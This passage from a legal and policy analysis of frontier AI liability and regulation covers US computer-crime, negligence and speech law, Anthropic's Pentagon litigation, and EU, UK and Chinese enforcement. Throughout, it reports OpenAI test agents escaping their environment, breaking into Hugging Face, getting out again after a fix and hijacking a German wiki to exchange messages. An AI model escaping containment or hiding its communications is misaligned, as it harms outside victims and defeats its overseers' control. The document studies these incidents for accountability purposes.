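Private groups are trying to use the Unfair Competition Law more ambitiously. Four days before Bonta's suit, Public Citizen and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no realistic plan for preventing harm. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want to halt further development.

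Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law, unlike the state, have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it had to spend staff time responding to the practice, so the groups may be able to proceed. Even if they do, a judge is less likely to halt an industry's work than to order one company to isolate its tests.

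### Computer-crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main federal law against hacking. Its central offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and obtaining information. Some offences in the Act require only that the person caused damage recklessly, or even without fault, but the person must still have intended the unauthorised access. For the offence of sending harmful code, a prosecutor must prove that the sender intended the damage.

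These requirements cause little difficulty when a user directs an attack. A criminal who tells a model to break into a bank intends the break-in, even if the model chooses the target computer and writes the exploit. Federal law also treats a person who wilfully causes a criminal act as if they had committed it. The case is harder if the user asks for something lawful, such as a competitor's prices, and the model hacks a database to get them. The user would probably lack the necessary intent, unless messages showed that the user knew what the model was doing and wanted it to continue.

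A developer whose model escapes a test environment is in a different position. OpenAI's instructions had ruled out the attack, and many of its agents recognised this, but a court cannot convict a model. A prosecutor also cannot simply attribute the model's aims to its developer, because a company normally commits a crime through employees who act on its behalf, and a model is not an employee.

A prosecutor would therefore look for someone at OpenAI who knew that agents were breaking into outside systems and intended this to continue. The staff who let the run go on after the alarm of 27 June are the obvious people to question, but the alarm came twelve days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Ignoring it may have been careless or even reckless, but that is not the same as intending a break-in. Courts accept wilful blindness in place of knowledge if a person believed something was very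 likely true and deliberately avoided confirming it. Nothing published so far shows that anyone at OpenAI did this.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, told KQED that if a foreign state had intentionally carried out the same intrusion, it would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and led to an indictment or sanctions. The damage to the victim would be the same, but a person would have decided to cause it.

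The enforcement priority in section 4 of Executive Order 14409 does not change this, because a president can only decide which cases prosecutors pursue first and cannot remove an element of an offence. The Federal Register text lists the laws on identity fraud and wire fraud beside the one on computer crime.

Victims can also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if, for example, they lose at least $5,000 within a year. But the Act excludes claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software. A company in Hugging Face's position would therefore have a better chance under ordinary negligence law.

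State prosecutors are looking at developers' responsibility for a different kind of harm. According to the Florida Attorney General, the state opened a criminal investigation after prosecutors read conversations between ChatGPT and a man who killed two people at Florida State University in 2025. A human intended that crime, and the question is whether OpenAI shares responsibility for what ChatGPT told him.

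### Negligence

To win a negligence case, a cyberattack victim has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused harm that the law compensates. The victim does not have to prove that anyone intended the attack.

Judges sometimes describe reasonable care with a formula. A precaution is required if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that pausing a test to investigate an alarm costs $2 million, and that without the pause there is a 10 per cent chance of a $50 million loss. The expected loss is $5 million, so a reasonable developer would pause. Few companies can estimate P this precisely, but an alarm should make them raise their estimate. OpenAI's earlier warnings would therefore be important evidence in a negligence case.

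Since January 2026, California has not allowed a defendant that developed or used an AI system to avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that something else caused it.

The type of loss can also defeat a claim. Hugging Face could seek the cost of investigating and repairing its systems, although OpenAI might dispute whether an intrusion counts as damage to property. Customers who lost sales while a service was offline would find it harder to recover their losses, because in 2019 the California Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a large gas leak recover purely economic losses through negligence. A cyberattack can cause this kind of loss to thousands of companies that the attacker did not target.

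### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove carelessness. Sellers of defective products already face it, and some plaintiffs want courts to apply it to AI models too. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT in June. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that two of the ten claims are for product liability and calls them the most consequential. In a private suit, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) pleads both strict product liability and negligence, so the plaintiff can still win if a court decides that ChatGPT is not a product.

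Product liability fits a test accident badly because it covers products put on the market, and OpenAI never sold the internal model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. The rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, is a closer match. It makes a company pay for the damage even if it was careful. Courts consider, among other things, whether reasonable care can remove the danger, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, which suggests that negligence law is enough. But OpenAI's agents got out again after a repair, so careful developers may still have accidents.

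Congress could settle the matter by statute, as the liability clause in the SAFE AI draft is meant to do. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over the harm they cause.

The main argument for strict liability is that the developer controls the test and holds nearly all the evidence. A victim may be unable to find out which alarm somebody ignored, but it can usually show that the developer's agents entered its systems. A developer that pays for every accident also has a reason to look for precautions that no court has yet required. But it might run fewer dangerous tests, including those that reveal what a model can do before attackers get it. A legislature could limit this effect by applying strict liability only when a test reaches outside systems, so a developer that keeps its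 tests isolated would pay nothing.

Neither form of liability works well for a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Once a possible loss is large enough to bankrupt a company, a larger one gives it no further financial reason to be careful. According to the advocacy groups' complaint, Anthropic warned investors in November that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could underwrite.

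### How large a fine has to be

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is about ten minutes' revenue. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

California's Unfair Competition Law has a much smaller limit per violation, but the total depends on what a court counts as one violation. The table assumes that both OpenAI defendants pay the maximum in each Unfair Competition Law example.

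| Penalty | Total | Share of $50 billion revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2,500 for each of 80 losses of control | $400,000 | 0.0008% |
| Maximum SB 53 fine for one violation | $1 million | 0.002% |
| Maximum New York fine for one repeat violation | $3 million | 0.006% |
| $2,500 for each of 17,600 actions against Hugging Face | $88 million | 0.18% |
| Fine of 3 per cent of revenue | $1.5 billion | 3% |
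| $2,500 for each of a million Californians who read a misleading statement | $5 billion | 10% |

The last example is hypothetical, and judges can set a lower amount per violation. But it shows why the deception claim could be worth far more than one would expect from the number of incidents. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. Florida's consumer law allows up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026), so the state could reach a large total with fewer violations.

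A fine deters a company that considers only money if

q × F > S

where q is the chance that the company has to pay, F is the fine and S is what it saves by breaking the rule. Suppose that isolating a test properly would delay a launch and cost a developer $20 million, and that a developer that skips this step has a one in four chance of paying a fine. The fine would have to exceed $80 million. A $1 million fine would not be enough even if the developer were certain to pay it. A $1.5 billion fine would deter the developer even if the chance of paying it were only 1.4 per cent.

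Small fines still have some effect, because companies also care about their reputations and about being able to sell to governments. But a legislature that relies on small fines should at least make violations easy to detect. Very large fines give a developer more reason to hide an incident. A law can reduce this problem by reserving percentage fines for serious breaches and concealment, and by lowering the fine for a company that reports promptly.

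Unlike a fine, a court order or settlement can require a company to change its practices. In August, Bonta and a coalition of other attorneys general announced a $17 billion settlement with Meta over social media's effects on children, which also requires Meta to change how its products work and accept an independent auditor. A similar order against OpenAI could require it to keep certain tests off the internet, run live monitoring and let an auditor inspect the logs. The order's terms would have to be specific enough for a judge to tell whether OpenAI had obeyed, because a company that breaks such an order can be held in contempt of court.

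## Defending the rules in court

A developer that faces a fine or a halting order can also ask a court to strike down the rule behind it. Even if the legislature granted the power clearly enough to satisfy the major questions doctrine, the developer can argue that the rule restricts speech. It can also argue that officials gave it no fair hearing, that they were punishing it for its opinions, or that a state has regulated something only Congress may regulate. These are mostly constitutional arguments, so some remain available even against export controls, where Congress has barred ordinary court review.

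### Computer code as speech

In the 1990s, courts had to decide whether the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish the source code (the version of a program that people write and read) of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The government treated encryption as a munition and required him to get a licence first. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this licensing scheme unlawfully restrained speech, because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

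Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that source code is protected speech, but added that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. A year later, the Second Circuit also accepted that code can be speech, but it upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

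Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply these cases to AI. They argue that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not model weights, which are instructions to a machine. They compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect. *Bernstein* left that question open, since Snuffle was source code. The comparison is still reasonable, because people don't learn ideas by reading model weights. Both work at organisations concerned with AI risk and would like such rules to survive, but they set out the objections fairly.

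The best case for protecting model weights under the First Amendment starts with the difficulty of separating a language model's function from expression. The model writes sentences, whereas an encryption program scrambles data. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad, so a ban on a model might violate its users' rights even if the weights themselves are not speech. In 2024 the Court said that a social media company's choices about which posts to show can be protected expression, and a company that shapes a model's character by training it to follow written principles could claim the same protection. A compulsory safety test might then pressure the company to change what its model says.

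These arguments would be powerful against a rule about a model's political answers, but they are much weaker against a rule about breaking into networks, because an agent that steals credentials is not addressing anyone. Exploit code is a harder case because a person can read it and learn from it, which makes it more like Snuffle than the weights are. A regulator would therefore be safer basing a decision on what a model did on a cyber range than on a list of forbidden answers.

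The Supreme Court has not settled whether an AI model's output is speech. In May 2025, in an early ruling in a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

### Prior restraint and licensing

A prior restraint stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards, and courts presume it unconstitutional. When the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, it lost because it could not show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A district court made a rare exception in 1979 when it blocked a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A rule that forbade researchers to publish a jailbreak technique or a training method would probably have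 to pass the same strict test.

A licensing law is easier to defend, according to Mark and Scher. Even if a court treated the release of a model as speech, they argue, the law could stand with four safeguards, which courts developed in cases about film censors and other permit schemes:

- **Clear standards.** The law states which abilities or test results justify a refusal, so an official cannot refuse for some other reason.
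- **A short deadline.** The agency has to decide by a fixed date and cannot block a release by doing nothing.
- **Prompt court review.** A judge can examine a refusal while the release still matters commercially.
- **A burden on the government.** Officials have to justify the refusal.

The last safeguard conflicts with one of the main attractions of licensing, that the developer has to show its model is safe. A drafter could reconcile the two by requiring the developer to supply the test evidence and the agency to defend any refusal in court.

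The GPT-5.6 review had none of these safeguards, so it would have been very hard to defend if it had been compulsory. The July FRONTIER Act does better, although its court review comes late.

The safeguards can be looser if a rule has nothing to do with the content of speech. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that a city issuing permits for large events in its parks did not need all of the safeguards, although it still needed standards clear enough for a court to check. But if a judge decided that a safety test targeted content, the government would have to show that the test was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

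Mark and Scher think a safety licence could pass even that test. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that an attack was imminent. The evidence of danger is stronger now than when they wrote in 2025, because AI agents have since broken into real companies. But *Holder* concerned people working directly with named foreign groups, and the Court limited its ruling to such cases. A developer that publishes weights offers them to everyone, so the case may help the government less than Mark and Scher hope.

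### Compelled disclosure

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make a company speak. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, a state may require a business to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells, as long as the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts are much stricter when a law makes a company express opinions.

In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled against two California disclosure laws on this ground. One required online services to report on whether their designs might expose children to harmful material. The other required social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought both laws made companies give opinions on contested subjects.

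A developer could cite these rulings to challenge the duty to publish a safety framework, because deciding which risks are catastrophic and how to limit them partly requires judgment. The state could reply that the risk of a model breaking into a hospital's network is a technical matter, and that the law does not require developers to give a view on anyone's lawful speech. The state has the better argument, but the Ninth Circuit's treatment of risk reports makes the result less certain than it would be under the *Zauderer* test alone.

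Incident reports, test logs and records of alarms are safer from a speech challenge than public statements because they mostly contain facts and go to officials in confidence. A regulator worried about such a challenge should ask for these first, and require public statements only where the public needs them.

Developers may also object that disclosure takes their trade secrets. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker could seek compensation if the government revealed data it had promised to keep confidential. An agency should therefore say who may see a developer's data before it collects any.

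### Notice, reasons and appeal

The Constitution forbids federal and state governments from taking away liberty or property without due process of law. To decide how much process a company is owed, courts weigh the company's interest, the risk that officials will make a mistake, the extent to which additional procedure would reduce that risk, and the government's reasons for moving quickly.

A company that only hopes for a licence has a weaker due process claim than one that already holds a licence. Partly for this reason, Mark and Scher consider due process a minor obstacle to a licensing law, but they advise legislators to specify what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. Withdrawing a model's approval would require more procedure than refusing to approve a new model.

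A company has stronger procedural rights when officials publicly call it a danger and also take away a legal right. Under the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in one of Anthropic's suits against the Defense Department, officials must notify a domestic company before labelling it a national security risk, show it the unclassified material they plan to rely on, and let it answer at least in writing. They may act first and hear the company afterwards only if they can show a specific need for urgency.

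The case also shows why a hearing is useful to the government. In its only written analysis, the department said that Anthropic might switch off or alter its models during a military operation. But the department tests each new model before deploying it, and Anthropic cannot reach the model after that. Anthropic could have corrected this mistake in a letter. In the June dispute over Fable, an exchange of evidence might also have shown the government that smaller models could write the same exploit.

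Courts often allow some evidence to stay classified if the company gets an unclassified summary it can answer. They are much less likely to accept a classified rule, because a company cannot obey a limit it cannot know, and a judge cannot easily tell whether officials applied it consistently. The secret threshold in Executive Order 14409 is less open to legal challenge because the order attaches no penalty to crossing it. If Congress used the same threshold to require a licence, developers would have a strong claim that they lacked fair notice. De Mooy's public screen would remove most of this problem.

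### Anthropic's fight over the "supply chain risk" label

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February because the company would not drop its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

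The department relied on two statutes. Congress requires challenges to actions under one of them to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 March | Northern District of California | Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic at a preliminary stage |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | The court refused to suspend the designation during the case |
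| 27 August | Northern District of California | Anthropic won on most of its claims |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | The department won by two votes to one |
| 13 October | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

Anthropic argued in both courts that the government was retaliating against it for its speech. Both courts agreed that Anthropic's public statements on AI safety were protected and that the government's measures were harmful enough to count as retaliation, but they disagreed about the government's motive.

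The Northern District of California asked whether Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions. Once Anthropic showed that it was, the government had to prove it would have done the same anyway. The department's own memorandum hurt its case by attributing the increased risk partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Officials wrote it after two of the three measures it was supposed to justify. Their other conduct also suggested that they did not really fear sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its models, and after the designation a senior official told the company that a deal was "very close".

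The judges in Washington drew the opposite conclusion from much the same events. The majority wrote, "The nub of this dispute was contractual", as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the department gave it a share in a $200 million contract in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January. The department acted only when the company refused the contract term. The majority gave little weight to Hegseth's insults on social media.

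The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) holds that prompt notice and a later chance to object were sufficient procedure. The statute in that case lets an agency delay notice for urgent national security reasons. The California court found no urgency under the other statute.

The two decisions are compatible because they concern different measures. The D.C. Circuit considered whom the department may exclude from its own supply chain, and a customer can usually refuse a supplier whose terms it dislikes. The California case also covered a ban across the whole government and a boycott by private contractors, which the judge treated as uses of sovereign power. A safety regulator that halts a model is also using sovereign power, so the California decision better indicates how a court would treat the regulator's motives.

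The D.C. Circuit's reading of the statute has drawn criticism. The law defines a supply chain risk as a risk that someone may "sabotage" a product or otherwise manipulate it. The majority accepted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into its models could create such a risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the action, so she did not reach the speech claim. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. CCIA, a technology trade group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty and that one agency might even demand safeguards that another treats as a security risk.

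As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects it to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

A retaliation claim against the June export directive would raise the same questions. The government could point to the jailbreak report as a specific trigger that came after years of public criticism from Anthropic. Anthropic could point out that officials left comparable models alone and that Hegseth celebrated the directive. Under the California court's approach, the government would have to show that it would have sent the same directive to another developer whose model had the same flaw.

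A regulator can prepare for such a claim by recording its technical reasons before acting and comparing the model with its rivals. Officials who are negotiating contracts with the company should have no part in the decision. But courts may not quickly suspend even a poorly supported action. In April the D.C. Circuit left the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic in force after weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges interfering with military technology during a conflict (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*).

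### State laws and federal power

Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law under a doctrine called preemption. Congress can override state laws expressly, or it can regulate a subject so fully that it leaves no room for them. Federal law also overrides a state law if a company cannot obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do.

Since Congress has passed no frontier AI law, the state laws have little federal law to conflict with. A developer might argue that they conflict with the voluntary review in Executive Order 14409, but a company can take part in that review and still file a report in California. Congress could change this, and Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a proposal to bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years.

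Developers can also argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce. Courts usually strike down state laws that favour local businesses over out-of-state ones. They may also strike down a neutral law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits, but this is hard to prove. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms affected were in other states.

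The frontier laws look fairly safe under that decision because they treat local and outside developers alike, and many of the companies that bear the cost are in California. Their reporting deadlines differ but do not conflict. A state order to halt a model would be more vulnerable to challenge. If the developer could not separate the state's users from others, the order would shut the model down across the country, much as the June directive shut Fable down for Americans. A state could reduce this risk by limiting its order to users and computers within its borders.

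On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered too burdensome. In the order, he told the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most onerous ones. He also threatened to withhold some of those states' federal broadband funding and asked the Federal Communications Commission and the FTC to consider federal standards or policies that might override state rules.

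The order cannot override a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade a judge with the same arguments about commerce, preemption and speech that a developer would use. Agencies can attach new conditions to grants only if Congress has allowed them to.

Federal action against state AI laws has since focused on rules other than frontier safety laws. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported on a federal proposal that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed. In August, the Justice Department backed xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The arguments against laws that affect a model's answers do not easily apply to frontier safety laws, which mainly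 require plans and reports. The December order also did not stop New York and Illinois from completing their frontier laws in 2026.

### Rules and their weak points

The table assumes that a legislature has clearly authorised each rule.

| Rule | Free speech | Fair procedure | If a state adopts it | Likely weak point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidential incident reports | Low risk if the law asks for facts | Low risk | Low risk unless Congress preempts it | Officials later reveal trade secrets |
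| Published safety frameworks | Some risk, as compelled opinion | Low risk | Low risk unless Congress preempts them | Questions that call for opinions |
| Compulsory tests without a veto | Some risk if testers grade answers | Low risk if the developer can dispute the result | Some risk if states require incompatible tests | Scoring what a model says instead of what it does |
| Licence to offer a hosted model | Serious risk without the four safeguards | Serious risk if the agency gives no reasons | Serious risk if it controls access in other states | Vague standards or an open-ended wait |
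| Licence to publish weights | Serious risk, because publication resembles speech | Serious risk if the agency gives no reasons | Serious risk, because online publication reaches every state | The unsettled legal status of weights |
| Emergency halt | Serious risk if court review comes late | Serious risk without proof of urgency | Serious risk if the model goes offline nationwide | Thin evidence, or signs of retaliation |
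| Classified capability threshold | Serious risk if it decides who may release a model | Serious risk if crossing it carries a penalty | Unlikely to arise | Developers cannot know the rule |

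## Regulating foreign developers and open-weight models

The European Union regulates frontier models by controlling access to its market, because nearly all the ones Europeans use come from American or Chinese companies and it cannot supervise the places where those companies train them. Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has to follow the AI Act, and a company based elsewhere must appoint a representative in the EU. Britain has no comparable law, and China's rules mainly concern the content that models generate. No government can withdraw an open-weight model after people have downloaded it.

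### Duties under the AI Act

Article 55 of the Act places additional duties on developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. The Act exempts open-weight developers from some documentation requirements, but not if their model poses systemic risk.

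The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyber offence and loss of control among the large-scale harms that these developers must address. The July 2026 amendments postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, as the Commission explains, but enforcement against developers of general-purpose models began on schedule.

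A code of practice sets out in detail how to meet these duties. Most of the relevant developers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in July 2025, must show by other means that it complies. Every signatory must assess four risks, including cyber offence, which the code describes as including automatically discovering flaws and writing exploits, making attacks easier for beginners, and making attacks more damaging.

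The developer does this assessment itself and normally reports the results to the Commission's AI Office before release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, stressed in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that advanced models must be evaluated before they reach the EU market. But the Act does not require an official to approve the results, so it does not create a licensing requirement.

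The code also requires a developer to assign responsibility within the company for each part of risk management. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. People in these roles must have enough staff, money, information and computing power to do the work. After an incident like OpenAI's, an inspector could ask who owned the risk when the alarm came in on 27 June, and whether that person had the means to stop the test.

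The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code sets deadlines. A signatory has two days to make a first report if its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The five-day rule appears to cover a break-in that injures nobody, which the laws of California, New York and Illinois leave out.

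### The Commission's enforcement powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | First formal requests on 24 August |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Demand access to a model and test it, or appoint experts to do so | None announced |
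| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Request that a developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| Fines (Article 101) | Fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

The Act calls even a recall a "request", but the Commission can fine a company that refuses. It can require a developer to reduce a risk only if the Commission's own evaluation has given serious and substantiated grounds for concern. The text does not attach this condition to restricting or withdrawing a model, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". A developer would probably argue that the more drastic measure needs at least as much evidence, and EU courts might well agree, because they require measures to be proportionate. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts,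 although the Commission can shorten this period in an emergency.

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues". Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the first formal requests included extra questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. Virkkunen told the news site Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get and how companies monitor a model's use after release. A company that ignores a first request gets a second one and then risks a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

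It is unclear how many companies received the safety questions. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, but only some developers received the safety questions. Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), which carries a Reuters interview, gives the figure of 30 for the safety questions. It also puts the maximum fine at 7 per cent of turnover, but that is the Act's limit for prohibited practices such as manipulative AI systems. In the interview, Virkkunen confirmed that Chinese AI start-ups had also received requests.

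In response to the summer's attacks, the Commission has also used a binding power on the developers of cyber-capable models, but only to get information. It was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic in July, before it could compel answers (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

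The Commission's AI Office may not be ready to do much more. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the office's AI safety unit has just over 40 people, and The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports 36 in the enforcement unit. A think-tank report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Virkkunen said in July that the EU would expand its capacity to evaluate models, especially for cybersecurity, and aimed to have the expanded capacity working by 2027. Until then, the Commission can demand access to a model but may have to rely on outside experts to test it properly.

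### Whether the Act covers accidents in testing

The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, which is when the most dangerous tests take place. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI probably did not have to report its attack on Hugging Face, because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. He contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as those involving certified aircraft.

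Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, takes the opposite view of this attack but warns that developers may not have to report similar attacks in future. He sits on the Commission's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. The panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October.

The facts give some support to the broader reading. About 5 per cent of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, around the time the attack began. A developer cannot easily claim that such a model is still awaiting release. But the released model's involvement was a coincidence, and the same attack by the unreleased model alone would have been harder to bring under Article 55.

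Virkkunen told Reuters that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle. The Act requires developers to notify the Commission of some models while they are still in training, so it applies to at least some of what happens before release. But this duty to notify the Commission that a model exists does not require the developer to report what the model does in a test. The Commission could reduce the uncertainty with guidance, but only an amendment or a court ruling would settle it.

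OpenAI has reported at least two incidents. It told the AI Office about the one involving Hugging Face, and it later filed a report on a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over to exchange messages. The Commission would not say when it received the second report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The agents used the wiki in the spring, so the date would help show whether OpenAI reported the incident without undue delay. A Commission spokesman said incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to describe the planned remedies precisely.

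### What Britain can compel

Britain's AISI has publicly tested more frontier models than any EU body, but it has no statutory power to demand access to a model. A developer can refuse early access, withdraw from an agreement or release a model before testing is finished. The British government said in July 2024 that it would seek legislation on the most powerful models, but AISI still relies on voluntary agreements with developers.

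Other British laws cover parts of the problem. The data protection regulator can demand information from a company that mishandles personal data, inspect the company and fine it up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. These powers would help after a break-in that exposed British customers' records, but the regulator would be enforcing privacy law, not judging whether the model was safe. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can block the purchase of an AI company or valuable technology. They could stop a hostile buyer from acquiring a British laboratory, but could not use the Act to stop an American company from selling access to its own model.

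The Computer Misuse Act 1990, like American computer-crime law, is hard to apply to accidents, because a prosecutor has to prove that a person knew the access was unauthorised. The Act also makes it an offence to supply an "article", which includes programs and data, believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. A prosecutor might try to apply this offence to a company that published the weights of a model trained specifically to attack networks. The offence fits a general-purpose model poorly, because the model's developer can point to millions of lawful users and to the defenders who need it.

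Britain can also require operators of essential services, such as power and water, to protect their networks. This is its most useful power for now, since it works regardless of who made the attacker's model.

### What Chinese law requires before release

China already requires approval for many AI services. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, officials test a service before they register it, so registration works much like a licence.

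The assessment mainly concerns content. A national standard calls for companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, most of which involve political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct or violations of individual rights. A model could refuse every forbidden question and still be able to break into a corporate network. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China. They therefore do not cover purely internal use, and they may not cover a company that publishes weights only for foreign users.

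A separate Chinese rule from 2021 affects cyber-capable models more directly. Makers of software and network equipment must report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days. The rule also forbids anyone to give details of an undisclosed flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If Chinese companies use AI to search their products for flaws, the ministry may learn of many more flaws before patches exist, while foreign defenders who use the same products have to wait until the flaws are disclosed.

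Woodward and Rogoyski note that China has its own export controls and could restrict future models, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the value of delay

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. The company had tried to make the model less dangerous by removing cyberattack material from the training data. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so removing the material cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement.

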